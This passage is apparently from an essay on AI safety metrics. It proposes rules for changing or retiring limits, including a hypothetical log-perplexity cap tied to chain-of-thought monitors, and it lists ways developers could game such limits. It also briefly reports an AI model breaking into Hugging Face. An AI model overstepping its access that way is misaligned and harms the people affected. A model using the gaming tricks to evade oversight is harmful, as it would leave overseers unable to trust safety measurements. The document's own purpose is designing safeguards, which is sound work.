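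A score can also get worse while performance improves. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe how the percentage of crimes solved by the Dutch police fell while the police arrested more offenders and the courts punished more of them. The measure counted serious and minor crimes alike. More offenders were also acting in groups, so each arrest solved fewer crimes on average. The researchers who examined the figures recommended replacing the measure, and the other figures supported their recommendation. A developer whose safety score falls may have an equally good explanation, but it needs similar evidence to support it.

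Replacing a metric often brings no improvement. Meyer's *Rethinking Performance Measurement* cites surveys that asked American accountants to rate their organisations' performance measures. Between 1992 and 2001, the share who called them poor or less than adequate varied between 33 and 43 percent with no trend, although organisations kept changing their measures. The surveys don't support the idea that a new measure is usually better, though the accountants may have become harder to please.

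### One limit, several limits, an index or an argument

A developer can replace a single metric with several separate limits, a weighted index that combines several scores, or a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Form | How a developer could game it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| One limit | Make progress that the number misses, or change how it is measured | Anyone who can run the test |
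| Several separate limits | Drop or reinterpret whichever limit blocks a release | Anyone who can run all the tests |
| Weighted index | Offset a dangerous score with easy gains elsewhere, or change the weights | Anyone who has the separate scores and the weights |
| Safety case | Select favourable evidence, or choose a friendly judge | Experts with access to confidential material |

Using several limits instead of one leaves fewer gaps but produces more false alarms. If a safe model has a 5 percent chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one. The developer then has a fair reason to ask for leniency, but outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a bad reason. The tests may also share a fault. General capability scores from two sources seemed to show AI progress accelerating in 2024. *general capability and capabilities generally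 have no good y*, a forum post, suggests that the benchmarks behind both sets of scores could have made progress look like it was accelerating when it wasn't.

An index that averages several scores can hide the one that matters most. A model that handles 98 percent of dangerous requests safely in two subjects and 44 percent in biology averages 80 percent, and would pass a minimum of 75. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, a 1956 paper by V. F. Ridgway found that composite measures tend to have undesirable consequences for an organisation's overall performance. An index may be good enough for tracking general progress, but it is a poor way to limit a specific danger.

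A safety case can include evidence that no test captures, such as what happened when staff used the model, but it is the hardest of the four to check. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and say that the top two are not yet feasible. The first matches the best current practice, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. For now, readers of a safety case have to trust the company to some extent.

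The most promising arrangement is probably a small set of separate limits that determine when a developer must produce a safety case, with independent reviewers to judge it. The developer then couldn't hide a bad result by averaging it with better ones, or decide for itself when a safety case is needed.

### Five questions before a change

The following procedure is a proposal for anyone deciding what to do with a metric, and for outsiders who want to judge that decision afterwards.

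1. Is there evidence that the metric has stopped tracking the risk? Saturation, leaked answers or a rise in incidents while the score improves would count. The cost of meeting the limit would not. Without such evidence, the developer should keep the metric, or argue openly that the limit costs more than it is worth.
2. Can better measurement repair it? If the grader is at fault, the developer should correct it, score the old models again and set the limit at the same level of risk as before.
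3. Has anyone tested a successor? Evaluators should score the same models on both metrics and check both against direct evidence of the risk.
4. Who gains from the change? A change that helps the company may still be right, but somebody who does not benefit should review it.
5. Does the old limit hold until the new one applies? If it doesn't, the developer can release a model during the gap that would have failed both.

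The procedure would have allowed xAI to stop counting harmless role-play as dishonesty under its limit on lying. But xAI would have had to publish scores under both the old and new grading rules, and keep the limit at 50 percent while outsiders compared the results.

The fifth question needs an exception for metrics that are themselves dangerous. If a company found that rewarding its safety drivers for fewer disengagements made them wait too long to take over, it should stop the reward that day. A developer can also drop a limit without a successor when the risk has disappeared or another limit already covers it, but not merely because the metric is imperfect.

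### A retirement rule for a limit of 0.70

Suppose the leading developers agreed not to train a base model to a log-perplexity below 0.70 until they had a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The terms below, including the numbers, are hypothetical.

The agreement would first have to standardize the measurement. An independent auditor would score every company's base models in bits per byte on the same unpublished text. At an average of four bytes per token, 0.70 nats per token is about 0.25 bits per byte. The auditor would also score existing models on OpenAI's code to find which value on the new text corresponds to the old limit. A model would count as over the limit if its margin of error reached that value.

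Two tricks would need special rules. One is to make a model less confident, since *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows that confidence affects the score. Suppose a model picks the right one of two tokens 90 percent of the time. If it gives its choice a probability of 80 percent instead of 90, its log-perplexity rises from 0.33 to 0.36, although it makes the same choices. The auditor could undo this by rescaling each model's probabilities to minimize its log-perplexity, then comparing the result with the limit.

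The other trick is to change when the measurement takes place. Britain's health service once promised that nobody would wait more than two years for an operation, but it counted the wait only from the first hospital consultation. According to van Thiel and Leeuw, hospitals then postponed the consultations. A developer could stop pretraining at 0.71, have its model scored, and then call the rest of the pretraining "post-training". The auditor would therefore have to score later versions too.

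Next, the developers would write down what would show that the limit had failed. The auditor would keep 200 secret tasks that test dangerous abilities, give every new base model the same standard post-training, and record how many tasks it solved. Either of these results would count as failure:

- Two base models score within 0.01 of each other, but one solves at least 20 percentage points more of the tasks. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 points.
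- Log-perplexity falls by 0.05 over three successive base models, but they solve no more tasks than before.

The first result would mean the limit could miss a dangerous model, and the second would mean it might be holding back models for no benefit.

Using the same post-training for every model helps to separate two possible causes of a large gain at constant loss. If the base models differ in ways that perplexity doesn't detect, developers need a better measure of base models. If one company has found a better method of post-training, perplexity may still be a sound measure of base models, but finished models need a separate limit. Mowshowitz reads the chart in thezvi as showing that most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from better post-training. The agreement would therefore need a second limit from the first day, based on what finished models can do.

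The break-in at Hugging Face is another reason for the second limit. OpenAI's models had still not reached 0.70 when it published its scores in November, so a limit at that value would not have stopped the model that broke in four months earlier.

Reviewers would examine the evidence twice a year, as Erben and colleagues recommend for Europe's compute limit, and within 30 days of a serious incident or a failure result. The developers could submit evidence and correct errors but not vote. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At least two teams should interpret the results separately, since *Performance measurement in the public sector* (2002) advises against giving anyone a monopoly on interpreting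 performance figures.

If the reviewers found that the limit had failed, they would run a successor alongside it for at least a year. Because there might be too few new models to compare in a year, they would also keep both limits running until each had been applied to three new base models from at least two companies. During that time, a developer whose model would cross either limit would have to wait. This could delay a harmless model, especially after the second kind of failure, so the reviewers could let a particular model go ahead if its developer made a convincing safety case.

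Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an assumption fails. That is a good rule for permissions, but limits should stay in force, since a developer that has just learned it understands a risk less well than it thought has no reason to relax them.

A company outside the agreement might pass 0.70 first. The members could then suspend the limit, but they should give competition as the reason and not claim that the metric failed.

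| Part of the rule | Precedent | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Common measurement | Microsoft and OpenAI scored base models on the same code | One auditor's secret text for every company |
| Failure results fixed in advance | No close one | The whole idea |
| Outside review | METR has reviewed safety claims by Anthropic and OpenAI | Giving reviewers power over a limit |
| Old and new measures together | SpaceXAI reports results on an old and a new jailbreak test | Enforcing both limits |
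| Old limit stays until replaced | A limit in a statute works this way | Doing the same for a voluntary limit |
| Published reasons for a change | California's SB 53 requires them | Stating competitive reasons separately |

The hardest part would be getting developers to give outsiders power over the limit. Developers have let METR examine their claims but have kept the final decision for themselves. If the agreement were voluntary, a developer could withdraw when the reviewers ruled against it, so the rule would probably need a law or a contract with penalties behind it.
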